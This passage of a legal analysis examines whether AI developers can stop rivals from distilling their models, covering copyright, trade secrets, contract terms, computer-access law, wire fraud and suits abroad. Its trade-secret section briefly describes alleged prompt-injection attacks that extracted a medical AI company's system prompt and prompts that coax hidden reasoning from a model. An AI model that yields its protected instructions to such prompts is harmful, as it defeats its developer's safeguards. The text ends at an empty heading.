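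Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, puts short summaries called headnotes above court opinions. A start-up called ROSS wanted to train a competing search engine. It hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions that might answer it. The contractor's staff based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. On September 29, 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of 2,243 of them was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

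ROSS's customers saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes, much as users of a distilled copy see only the student's own sentences. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court considered this a slight difference at most, because ROSS and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find law. ROSS could have written its training questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because it was quicker, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS employees had also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials and by posing as someone else, which the court said counted against ROSS if good faith still mattered.

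*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* closely resembles case 3, since in both a company trains a rival product on another's question-and-answer material, through intermediaries and partly by deception. But Westlaw employed people to write its headnotes, so the ruling helps an AI developer only if the developer has first satisfied the authorship rule. ROSS's system also generated no text of its own, so later courts may treat a chatbot differently. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine.

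Developers might not want to rely on the ROSS ruling against distillers anyway, because some publishers could then use it against the developers. Developers could say that Claude doesn't replace the novels in its training data, whereas a distilled copy of Claude does replace Claude. That distinction is real, but it is weaker for programming manuals, news reports and legal summaries, which people consult for the same kind of information they now ask chatbots for.

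### Patents

A patent gives its owner control over a publicly described invention, such as a machine or a process. Someone infringes a process patent by carrying out the process. When a copier sends Claude a question, Anthropic's servers carry out any patented methods involved, and the copier receives text. Training on the text doesn't repeat those methods. American law also bars importing products made abroad by a process patented in the United States, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court limited that rule to physical goods and excluded information.

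A student model might infringe a patent if its internal design matched the patented one. Jenkins notes that the claimant would have to compare the designs, since similar behaviour doesn't prove that they match. K3's unusual layers show how different two models with similar scores can be. Google and others also hold patents on distillation techniques, but these apply no matter whose model's answers are used, including a company's own. Sokhansanj observes that the frontier developers haven't alleged patent infringement.

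### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law covers methods and doesn't require an author. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to it partly because other rights give their technology little protection.

The main federal statute for private trade secret claims is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under its definitions, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, nearly any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The claimant must then show that the defendant misappropriated the secret. A defendant does so by acquiring it when they knew or had reason to know that someone had used improper means to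 get it. Disclosing or using it without consent can also be misappropriation.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition".

Stolen weights are an easy case for trade secret law. The developer kept the file on guarded servers, its value depends on rivals not having it, and the intruder broke in. Someone who copies the model through its API never gets the file, so the developer needs to define the secret more broadly than the weights.

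Tishler sets out the account that developers would probably give. In this account, the secret is the aggregate of what the model has learned, which cost billions of dollars to produce. Instead of distributing the model, the developer let people query it under controlled conditions. It blocked access from some countries, checked accounts, banned training on the answers and hid the full reasoning traces. The copier lied to get around those controls and obtained a working approximation of that aggregate. Almost every step corresponds to something in the Act, since the controls are reasonable measures and opening an account under a false name is misrepresentation.

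Trade secret law protects only information that is secret, but developers send ordinary answers to anyone with an account, and customers publish them all the time. Sokhansanj thinks this makes a trade secret claim based on ordinary answers very unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's refusal to sell to customers in China doesn't help much, because information that hundreds of thousands of other customers can freely pass on doesn't become secret when its owner won't sell it to one buyer.

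The exclusion of reverse engineering is a further difficulty. The ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a practitioner's handbook, defines it as examining an item to work out how it functions and then creating a duplicate or something better. Courts accept this even when the maker used trade secrets to build the item. A rival that pays for an API under its own name, studies the answers and builds a competing model (case 4) appears to be reverse engineering in this sense.

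Tishler suggests that distillation may differ from dismantling a purchased machine, because the machine is a finished product that the maker released, while a distiller seeks learned capabilities that the developer deliberately withheld. But reverse engineers have always sought something the maker withheld. A soft-drinks company, for example, sells the drink but keeps the recipe secret, and a rival may lawfully taste the drink until it can make a similar one. Distillation is also a rather poor form of reverse engineering, since the copier gets similar behaviour but learns little about how the original works.

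The developer's terms might take case 4 outside the exclusion. Tishler regards it as an open question whether a customer who has promised not to train a rival on the answers can still claim to be a reverse engineer. The wording of the Act favours the customer, because it refers to breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to compete doesn't create that duty. The developer can still sue for breach of contract.

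In case 3 the developer can also point to the lie, which makes its claim stronger than in case 4, though perhaps not by much, because misrepresentation matters only if the liar obtained a secret. Someone who buys a blender under a false name and then copies it has not misappropriated the design. To succeed, the developer has to show that a large enough collection of ordinary answers can be secret even when no single answer is.

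### Compulife v. Newman

One federal appeals court has accepted an argument of that kind. Compulife sells software that compares life-insurance prices using an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of which Compulife gets before the insurers publish them. It also has a website where the public can get quotes by entering details such as their age, sex, state and smoking habits.

A group of competitors wanted the quotes for their own sites. They had an employee supervise a "scraping" attack, in which a program sends repeated requests to a website and saves the replies. Tishler reports that the attack collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. FisherBroyles (2024), a law firm's account of the case, reports the trial court's finding as 3 million to 43.5 million. Compulife's sales fell and fewer people signed up for free trials.

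Anyone could have got any of those quotes by filling in the form, but in 2020 the appeals court in Atlanta held that the competitors might still have used improper means. It reasoned that Compulife had let people collect as many quotes as they could by hand, but that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The judges compared the case to *du Pont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case in which two photographers took pictures of a half-built chemical plant from a plane. A rival could have learned du Pont's process from the pictures. The photographers hadn't trespassed, but the court in that case held that du Pont didn't have to put a roof over a construction site to keep its secret.

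After a second trial, Brasher and two colleagues upheld the judgment in August 2024. The competitors owed $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages, which is also the federal Act's maximum multiple. Each competitor was liable for the full sum, even though some were more at fault than others. If a court applied that rule to case 3, a reseller that hid the source of the requests could owe as much as the company that trained the model.

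Tishler can easily imagine a court extending the decision to distillation, and the two disputes look similar in scale. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, and in both disputes a competitor used software to collect far more answers than a person could. But the disputes differ in at least two important ways.

First, Compulife's program looked up rates in its secret database and displayed the result, so a person with enough quotes had a usable part of the database. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights. The developer's best reply draws on Hinton and colleagues' view of a model's knowledge as a pattern of which answers go with which questions. If the secret is that pattern, each answer does reveal a piece of it. But an insurance form allows a limited number of combinations of age, state and smoking habits, whereas people can ask a chatbot an unlimited number of questions,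 so the 28.8 million answers would be a minute part of the pattern. They matter because a student model can generalise from them to other questions, and learning a general skill from examples is harder to describe as taking someone's compilation.

The other difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI sell APIs so that programs can send requests in bulk. The 2020 ruling rested on a contrast between what people and programs can collect, and Compulife had implicitly invited only people. A bank's software may send Claude millions of questions in a month, and Anthropic wants that business. The number of requests therefore can't be what makes a distiller's conduct improper. The developer would have to rely on the false identities, and that argument wouldn't cover case 4.

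According to Proskauer's *scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret misappropriation*, the 2024 decision depended on the amount taken, because the competitors had scraped enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business. Under that test, a developer would have to show that the copied answers made the rival model much better, which outsiders have struggled to establish. Anthropic would find it easier to make this case against Alibaba than against DeepSeek, which accounted for only 150,000 exchanges.

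The ruling also binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in California. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* criticised the 2020 decision for expanding scrapers' liability when other appeals courts had been narrowing it under computer-access law. A California judge could follow *Compulife*, but would have to extend a contested decision to a very different kind of information.

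### Hidden reasoning and the OpenEvidence suits

The developer has a more natural trade-secret claim in Case 2, because a hidden reasoning trace is a specific text that the developer has withheld from every customer. Sokhansanj accepts that full non-public reasoning, or the probabilities a model assigns to each word, would change the legal analysis.

The developer would still have to prove that the copier obtained the actual secret. The reasoning that DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out for finished answers wouldn't count, because it didn't exist until DeepSeek asked for it, so Anthropic couldn't have been keeping it secret. Judges would also have to decide whether a clever prompt is an improper means. A prompt can trick a model into ignoring its instructions, but one could also call this testing a product.

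OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, took such questions to court in 2025. It sued three competitors, beginning in February with Pathway Medical, a Canadian firm. OpenEvidence alleged "dozens" of prompt-injection attacks, which are inputs written to make a system disclose information it is supposed to withhold. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported that Pathway had allegedly gained access by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida. The alleged secret was the system prompt, which Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says OpenEvidence considered one of its "crown jewels". Pathway replied that the suit was speculation and an attempt to thwart competition.

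After the telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October to pursue the same allegations in its suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). No judge had ruled on whether Pathway had stolen anything. OpenEvidence and Veracity Health told a California court on October 31 that they had agreed to settle a separate suit, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported, and they did not publish the terms. Doximity had asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's suit against it, and the two companies were still accusing each other in November.

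Even a clear win for OpenEvidence would have been of limited use to Anthropic. A system prompt is a short document that somebody wrote, and a court can compare it with what the defendant has. A ruling that a rival may not extract one would help a claim over hidden traces, but it would do little to support the theory that a model's behaviour as a whole is secret.

### Proving what the copier did with the answers

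Because acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability, a developer with good account records could in principle win without knowing how the copier used the answers. It would need to know much more to recover substantial damages, because the damages available under the Act all depend to some extent on what the copier did. A court can award the owner's actual losses plus any further gain to the copier, or a reasonable royalty, and can add up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct.

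Tishler describes an obvious defence, which is that the accused company used the teacher's answers to check its own model and never trained on them. Elon Musk said something similar of xAI in court. Checking and training both involve sending many structured questions and saving the replies, so they might look the same in the developer's logs. A student model that introduces itself as Claude would be useful but not conclusive evidence of training.

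The developer must also sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek in January 2025, so any claim over that conduct will expire by about January 2028.

### People who receive the copy later

The stranger in case 6, who downloads a distilled copy with open weights, has used no improper means but could still be liable under the Act. A person can be liable for using a secret if, at the time, they "knew or had reason to know" that it came through someone who had obtained it improperly. "Reason to know" means that a court can hold them responsible for ignoring what any sensible person would have noticed.

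The test applies at the time of use, so an innocent user can become a knowing one. An American start-up that downloaded Kimi K3 on its release day did so before the White House and three US agencies accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. If it was still using K3 in October, it could hardly claim to be unaware of the accusation. But an accusation published without evidence may not give a company reason to know that it is true. Tishler points out that the law on innocent recipients developed for secrets that pass between identifiable people and firms. It isn't obvious how that law applies to weights on a public download site.

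A June 2026 ruling suggests that courts will want specific facts about the recipient. xAI had sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees took secrets to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI "knowingly obtained or used" its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Asking a new employee about past work was not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A stranger who downloads a file from a company they have never dealt with should be safer still, since OpenAI wasn't liable even over people it had hired.

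The stranger can also argue, probably decisively, that information anyone can download is no longer secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a Californian appeals court refused to stop a man from republishing a program that unlocked DVDs, even though its author may have obtained the underlying secret improperly, because the program had already spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect. The same reasoning would apply to a popular open-weight model within days of its release. The developer's claim would then be against the company that released the copy, and that company's wrong would be more serious because it had destroyed the secret.

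Someone who trains on a public dataset of chatbot answers (case 5) is in a similar position, and usually a better one, because ordinary answers were never secret. The risk is greater if the dataset contains leaked reasoning traces and is advertised as such, and the person downloads it before it becomes widely known. The users who wrote the questions in the dataset may also own the copyright in them, which would give them a claim that the AI developer doesn't have.

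### The EU and the UK

European law leads to much the same result. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which the UK adopted before leaving the Union, weights and training methods can be trade secrets, but Jenkins finds it "a bit of a stretch" to say the same of outputs available to thousands of users. Recital 16 of the Directive treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless a contract forbids it. That exception makes the developer's terms more important than they are under the American Act, and could give Anthropic or OpenAI a better argument in case 4 as well as case 3. The Directive is also tougher on later commercial users, because it covers people who sell goods that benefit significantly from a misappropriated secret if they ought to have known about it, though a court would first have to treat an AI service as "goods". Unlike American law, British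 copyright law has since 1988 provided for computer-generated works with no human author, and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements for creating the work. That could be the developer or the user who typed the prompt, and the government has considered abolishing the rule.

### Results for the six cases

The table shows how a claim by the original developer would probably fare under American law.

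| Case | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen weights | Good for source code, uncertain for weights | Possible if the intruder runs a patented method | Strong |
| 2. Hidden reasoning traces | Weak, no human author | None | Plausible if the copier got the real traces |
| 3. Answers through false accounts | Weak, no human author | None | Doubtful, even with the deception |
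| 4. Answers bought openly, against the terms | Weak, no human author | None | Very weak |
| 5. Public dataset of answers | Weak, though users may own their prompts | None | Very weak unless it contains leaked secrets |
| 6. Download of an open-weight copy | Very weak | Only if the copy itself uses a patented design | Very weak once the copy is widely available |

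## Breach of terms, unauthorised access and enforcement abroad

AI developers' stronger legal claims depend on how the copier got the model's answers, not on owning anything. The copier may have broken a contract, entered a computer system without permission, or lied.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all banned using their services to train rival models. Henderson and Lemley (2025) collected the clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's terms for the Gemini API, dated February 2025, prohibited developing competing models and trying to extract or replicate the underlying model. Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 were broader and prohibited using Claude to develop any competing product or service. Developers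 revise these terms often. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had violated its terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

Some terms also limit automated collection. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) considers contract a more promising route than intellectual property, and quotes OpenAI's rule that users may not "[a]utomatically or programmatically extract data or Output". That rule can't apply literally to API customers, and the 2023 version exempted them. A business that sends OpenAI ten million questions through the API probably doesn't breach the terms until it trains a competing model on the answers.

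A court must first find that the customer agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a customer clicked to accept, and often refuse to enforce terms that were only available through a link on the site. Henderson and Lemley report that Claude's users had to accept terms to create an account. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, observe that very few people read such terms, but not having read them would be a weak excuse for a company that had accepted them thousands of times under different names.

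### Resellers and datasets

A contract binds only those who made it. A Beijing developer that opens accounts under invented names has still made the contracts, but many of the alleged copiers went through intermediaries. Anthropic says they used commercial resellers that spread requests across its own API and third-party clouds, and that one such network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee DeepSeek had also used third-party services to conceal its access. In such cases the reseller accepted the terms, and if the requests went through a cloud company, the contract may be with that company.

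The rival's liability then depends on its deal with the reseller. Under ordinary agency law, a company that hires someone to buy on its behalf is usually a party to the purchase, even if the seller doesn't know the company is involved. A reseller that buys access in bulk and sells it to anyone is not acting as an agent for its customers, so only the reseller has broken its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could sue the rival for inducing the breach, but would have to prove that the rival knew about the terms. Henderson and Lemley also report that courts in generative AI cases have dismissed related claims because they were in substance copyright claims.

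Some commentators doubt that someone who runs queries for another company breaks the developer's terms, since developers generally let customers share the answers they receive. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms dealt with this by barring customers from unapproved resale and from helping a third party train a competing model.

Someone who downloads a public dataset of chatbot answers has not agreed to the developer's terms by doing so. Meta lost on a similar point in 2024, when a federal judge held that its terms didn't prohibit Bright Data, a data-collection company, from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

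### Henderson and Lemley's case against the terms

Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubt that a ban on training competitors binds even the customers who agreed to it. Their main argument has five steps:

1. The developer has no copyright in its model's answers.
2. Copyright leaves some material unprotected on purpose, so that the public can use it.
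3. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights. Lawyers call this preemption, and it can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect.
4. Contract law is state law, and a ban on training controls how customers may copy the answers and what they may make from them, which is what a copyright does.
5. Courts should therefore refuse to enforce the ban.

The closest precedent Henderson and Lemley cite is a dispute over song lyrics, whose facts they call "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation". Genius, a website whose users transcribe lyrics, accused Google of taking the transcriptions through an intermediary. Genius didn't own the songs, so it sued over its terms of service. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim.

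Henderson and Lemley also rely on a 2024 ruling by Judge William Alsup in San Francisco, in a suit that X, formerly Twitter, brought against Bright Data for scraping posts. Alsup found three conflicts with copyright law. X's users owned their posts and had given X no right to exclude others, X's terms would have eliminated fair use, and the terms would have restricted access to material that nobody can own, such as user names. Henderson and Lemley think a training ban raises all three conflicts. They add that AI developers themselves claim fair use when they train on other people's work.

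If copyright law doesn't displace the ban, they can still argue that agreements not to compete are against public policy. California, where all three developers are based, voids many such agreements.

### Why the terms might survive

The best reply is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1996. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The court enforced the licence even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, restricts only those who accept it.

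A ban on training fits that reasoning well. It doesn't restrict a stranger who finds the same answers in a public dataset, as Henderson and Lemley themselves emphasise. But if the terms can't bind strangers, they are much less like a copyright than step 4 of the argument requires.

Many courts follow *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey that counted the appeals court for California among them, though they think that court may since have moved away. The Genius ruling was a non-precedential order. X's case concerned posts that anyone could see, and Alsup distinguished it from a negotiated contract "between two sophisticated parties", which might describe a large API deal between two AI companies. Henderson and Lemley also acknowledge that no court has decided whether machine-written text falls within copyright's field, though they expect that it does. If it doesn't, copyright law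 provides no basis for displacing the contract.

*Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) weakens the public-policy argument against these bans, because the California Supreme Court held that contractual restraints between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable. OpenAI bans customers only from using its answers to compete with it, so its ban should be easier to defend than Anthropic's broader one.

Scraping cases also show that courts can enforce terms against companies that use false accounts. LinkedIn spent years in litigation with hiQ, a company that scraped its members' profiles. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. A Californian court would probably enforce a training ban against a company that had accepted it. Henderson and Lemley concede that this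 is "quite possible", though they expect long litigation.

### What a breach is worth

A successful contract claim might bring in very little money. Contract damages are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the copier in case 4 had done so, Anthropic would have sold fewer answers. To recover more than a token sum, Anthropic would have to prove that customers left for the student model and that they wouldn't have left if the model had been trained without Claude's answers. The dispute over how much Fable contributed to Kimi K3 shows how hard that would be.

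A developer could set the damages for a breach in its terms. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts collected beyond a daily limit. At the same rate per answer, damages for the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would be $432,000. A developer could choose a higher rate, but courts reject sums that look like a penalty rather than an estimate of the loss. A court order to stop collecting answers might be worth more to the developer than damages, at least against a company that obeys American courts.

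### Computer access after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. It applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

For years many courts let companies use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who had only broken a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The department's rules forbade this, but he was allowed to use the database, so the Court held that he had not violated the Act. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person is either allowed to access a system or not, and someone who is allowed doesn't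 commit the offence by having a bad purpose.

Like Van Buren, a customer who pays for Claude and trains a rival model on its answers has authorised access but uses it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley write that the Act "does not control use of the material once it is lawfully accessed". In August 2025, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that employees with legitimate access don't violate the Act by breaking their employer's policies unless there is "evidence of code-based hacking", according to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025).

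Anthropic's refusal to serve customers in China restricts who may access its models, rather than what they may do with them afterwards. The Supreme Court left open whether a restriction on access must be technical to count under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or can exist only in a contract or policy. If a contract or policy is enough, a Chinese developer using a false account violates the Act with its first request. If the restriction must be technical, Anthropic has to show that the developer got past a technical barrier.

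Henderson and Lemley doubt that the Act covers people who use clever prompts to get a model to output what its developer wanted to block, such as its hidden reasoning (case 2). The US Copyright Office has similarly said that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't violate a separate law against breaking digital locks.

### Returning after a ban

A claim for unauthorised access is stronger once the developer has told the copier to stop using the service. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route against mass distillation, because AI companies often close accounts when they detect it and the copiers return under other names.

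The leading example is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site where people could see their accounts on several social networks together, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures was not liable merely for breaking Facebook's terms, but was liable for continuing after the letter. The same court had earlier upheld the convictions of former employees who borrowed a colleague's login after their employer cancelled theirs, as the Third Circuit recounts in *United States v. Frances Eddings* (2025). A banned developer that continues through a reseller's working accounts is doing something similar.

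The owner has to withdraw permission. In *Eddings*, a woman resigned from a job with a cancer charity but could still open a board member's email account, because nobody had disabled the link on her computer. She and a friend, Frances Eddings, used the emails to demand money. The appeals court threw out Eddings's conviction because the charity had done nothing to end the woman's access and no contract made that access depend on her job. The judges noted that people may not know their permission has ended until the owner takes some action, and that the Act punishes only intentional conduct.

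This could be a problem for AI companies that ban accounts without knowing who runs them. If an account is registered to "John Smith", the company behind it could claim that the ban never revoked its own access. Facebook avoided this problem by writing to Power Ventures directly. Anthropic would be wise to send such letters to Alibaba and Moonshot, because anything they collected afterwards would be easier to challenge in court.

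The Second Circuit's *USA v. Cuomo* (2025) shows which barriers count towards unauthorised access. Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff started unemployment claims in the debtors' names on state websites, which then displayed the debtors' employers. When states blocked the company's network address, staff disguised it with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another address. Cuomo received 45 months in prison for computer fraud and related crimes.

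That looks much like case 3, but the court relied on impersonation rather than the disguised address. Anyone could open an account on New York's site with a name and a working email address. To reach employment records, users also had to enter a Social Security number and postal address that showed they were the person concerned, and Cuomo's company passed that check by impersonating people. A chatbot account that needs only an email address resembles the first step, which the court did not treat as the relevant barrier. If the developer checks passports or company records, and the copier supplies someone else's, the case is much closer to Cuomo's. Cuomo also obtained private records about other people, whereas a distiller gets answers that the developer would have given to any accepted customer.

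Even a successful civil claim would mostly cover the cost of responding to the intrusion and of any interruption to service, because the Act defines loss mainly in those terms. The claimant generally has to show at least $5,000 of such loss within a year. Facebook eventually won about $80,000. The claimant has only two years to sue, a year less than for trade secrets, so any claim OpenAI has under the Act over the conduct it complained of in January 2025 will expire by about January 2027.

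The older tort of trespass to personal property is even less useful. In California it requires harm to the computers themselves, which is hard to show when the developer charges for each request.

### Wire fraud

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the wrong in these campaigns is fraud, and that the United States should punish the fraud and leave distillation alone. Wire fraud is the obvious charge. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

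- a scheme to obtain money or property
- a false statement important enough to influence the victim's decision
- an intent to defraud
- an electronic communication across state or national borders

The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. In case 3, the false identity should satisfy the second requirement, because Anthropic would have refused the customer if it had known the truth. Requests from Beijing to an American server satisfy the last requirement. The property requirement is harder to meet, because the Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is not enough. The copier must be trying to obtain something the law traditionally treats as property.

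A copier accused of fraud has had a weaker defence in saying that it paid full price for every answer since the US Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States* in 2025. The Court held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to cause the victim a financial loss. But the contractors in *Kousisis* were after money, while a copier gets text and the use of processors. Confidential business information can be property, but ordinary chatbot answers aren't confidential. Prosecutors would do better to argue that the copier obtained scarce computing time, especially if it used free credits or cheap subscriptions, though no court appears to have settled the point for AI services.

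Only the government can prosecute wire fraud. To sue over it, a private company would have to use racketeering law, which requires a pattern of crimes and an injury within the United States.

### Cases 3, 4 and 5

| Case | Contract | Computer access | Wire fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Answers through false accounts | Good against whoever accepted the terms, harder if a reseller did | Uncertain at first, strong after an explicit ban | Plausible if computing time counts as property |
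| 4. Answers bought openly, against the terms | Probably good, but with small provable damages | None unless the developer withdraws access | Weak without a lie |
| 5. Public dataset of answers | None against the person who downloads it | None | None |

A company can move between these cases. The openly paying customer in case 4 moves to case 3 if the developer bans it and it returns under another name. A company that secretly pays someone to gather answers and post them as a "public" dataset can't claim the protection of case 5, because it arranged the collection.

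### A suit against a developer in Beijing

Suppose Anthropic sued a Beijing developer in San Francisco over case 3, for breach of contract, unauthorised access and misuse of trade secrets. The court would first need jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. This would be fairly simple to establish if the developer had accepted terms that name a Californian court. If a reseller had accepted them instead, Anthropic would have to show that the developer deliberately directed its conduct at California or, for some federal claims, at the United States as a whole. Millions of requests to an American company's model would help to show this.

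The trade-secret claim could reach conduct abroad if Anthropic had a secret to protect, which is doubtful for ordinary answers. *Motorola v. Hytera* involved a Chinese radio maker that hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 the appeals court in Chicago held that the federal trade-secret statute covers foreign conduct if an act in furtherance of the wrong took place in the United States. Hytera met that test by promoting the resulting radios at American trade shows, which made it liable for profits on sales around the world. The trade-secret award came to about $407 million. A Chinese developer that sells access to its distilled copy in the United States might also have committed such an act.

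Anthropic would then have to deliver the court papers. Under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty China has joined, a government office in Beijing handles the delivery of papers from foreign lawsuits, which can take a year or more. China objects to delivery by post, and American judges have disagreed about whether email is allowed. A defendant with an American subsidiary may be much easier to serve.

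Proof would be harder. Anthropic has its own logs, but it needs to establish "who acted, under which account, with what intent, and with what measurable harm", as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* puts it. The best evidence of what happened to Claude's answers is in the defendant's training data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can order disclosure anyway and, if the defendant refuses, may allow the jury to assume that the missing data would have hurt the defendant's case. That assumption helps show that the defendant trained on Claude's answers, but not how much damage it caused.

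If the developer does not appear in court, Anthropic could ask for a default judgment, though it would still have to justify the amount it claims. To collect in China, it would need a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. Chinese courts have recognised a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on public policy grounds, and Beijing has called the distillation accusations groundless. A Chinese court would be more likely to enforce an arbitration award, if the terms provide for arbitration, because China and the United States belong to a treaty that requires courts to enforce most foreign awards.

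Assets outside China are therefore more useful to a claimant. Alibaba has foreign businesses and a good deal to lose in the United States, while a start-up whose staff and servers are all in Beijing may have almost no American assets to seize. Hytera cared about the American market. In 2022 it asked a Shenzhen court to rule on its newer radios. In 2024 the American trial judge ordered it to stop pursuing that case, then imposed a fine of $1 million a day and a worldwide halt to its radio sales. Hytera withdrew the Chinese suit, seven years after Motorola first went to court.

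Anthropic might instead try to keep the copy out of the country. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets without having to collect money from the foreign company. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that this power covers only physical articles. The Commission therefore couldn't block the digital designs for dental aligners that ClearCorrect's partner in Pakistan sent to Texas, where ClearCorrect used them to print dental models. Model weights are also digital files, so the Commission could perhaps block imports of robots or phones containing a distilled copy, but it couldn't stop Americans from downloading the weights.

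### No test case yet

No lawsuit or prosecution against a Chinese developer over distillation was publicly known by early December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns the alleged smuggling of computer servers to China, which is an export-control offence. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so charges over distillation would mainly stop the accused from travelling.

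The cost and the poor prospects of collecting largely explain why the AI companies haven't sued, but Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on text from other people's websites, many of which have terms against it. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, writes that site owners enforce such bans only loosely, because it isn't always clear when the terms are binding. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms against a distiller would make that clearer, and site owners could then use the ruling against the developer. The developer could also lose, and if the court ruled that copyright law displaces the training ban, every customer, American or Chinese, would know it could safely ignore the ban.

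## Competitive harm to the original developer

Copying could harm American AI developers in three senses. The first is lost sales. If a law firm switches from Claude to a cheaper model trained on Claude's outputs, Anthropic loses a customer, just as it would if the firm switched to a rival that had copied nothing. The second is a weaker incentive to invest, because a developer that expects to lose customers to a copy may spend less on its next model. The third is harm to competition, where buyers get worse or more expensive products because fewer companies can compete for their business.

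The US Supreme Court has said since the 1960s that antitrust law protects "competition, not competitors", and a distilled copy normally gives buyers one more product to choose from. Copying could still harm competition if a subsidised developer sold its copy below cost until its rivals left the market, then raised the price. Open weights would make that price rise hard to sustain, since any company with enough chips could keep selling the old model cheaply.

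### The free-riding argument

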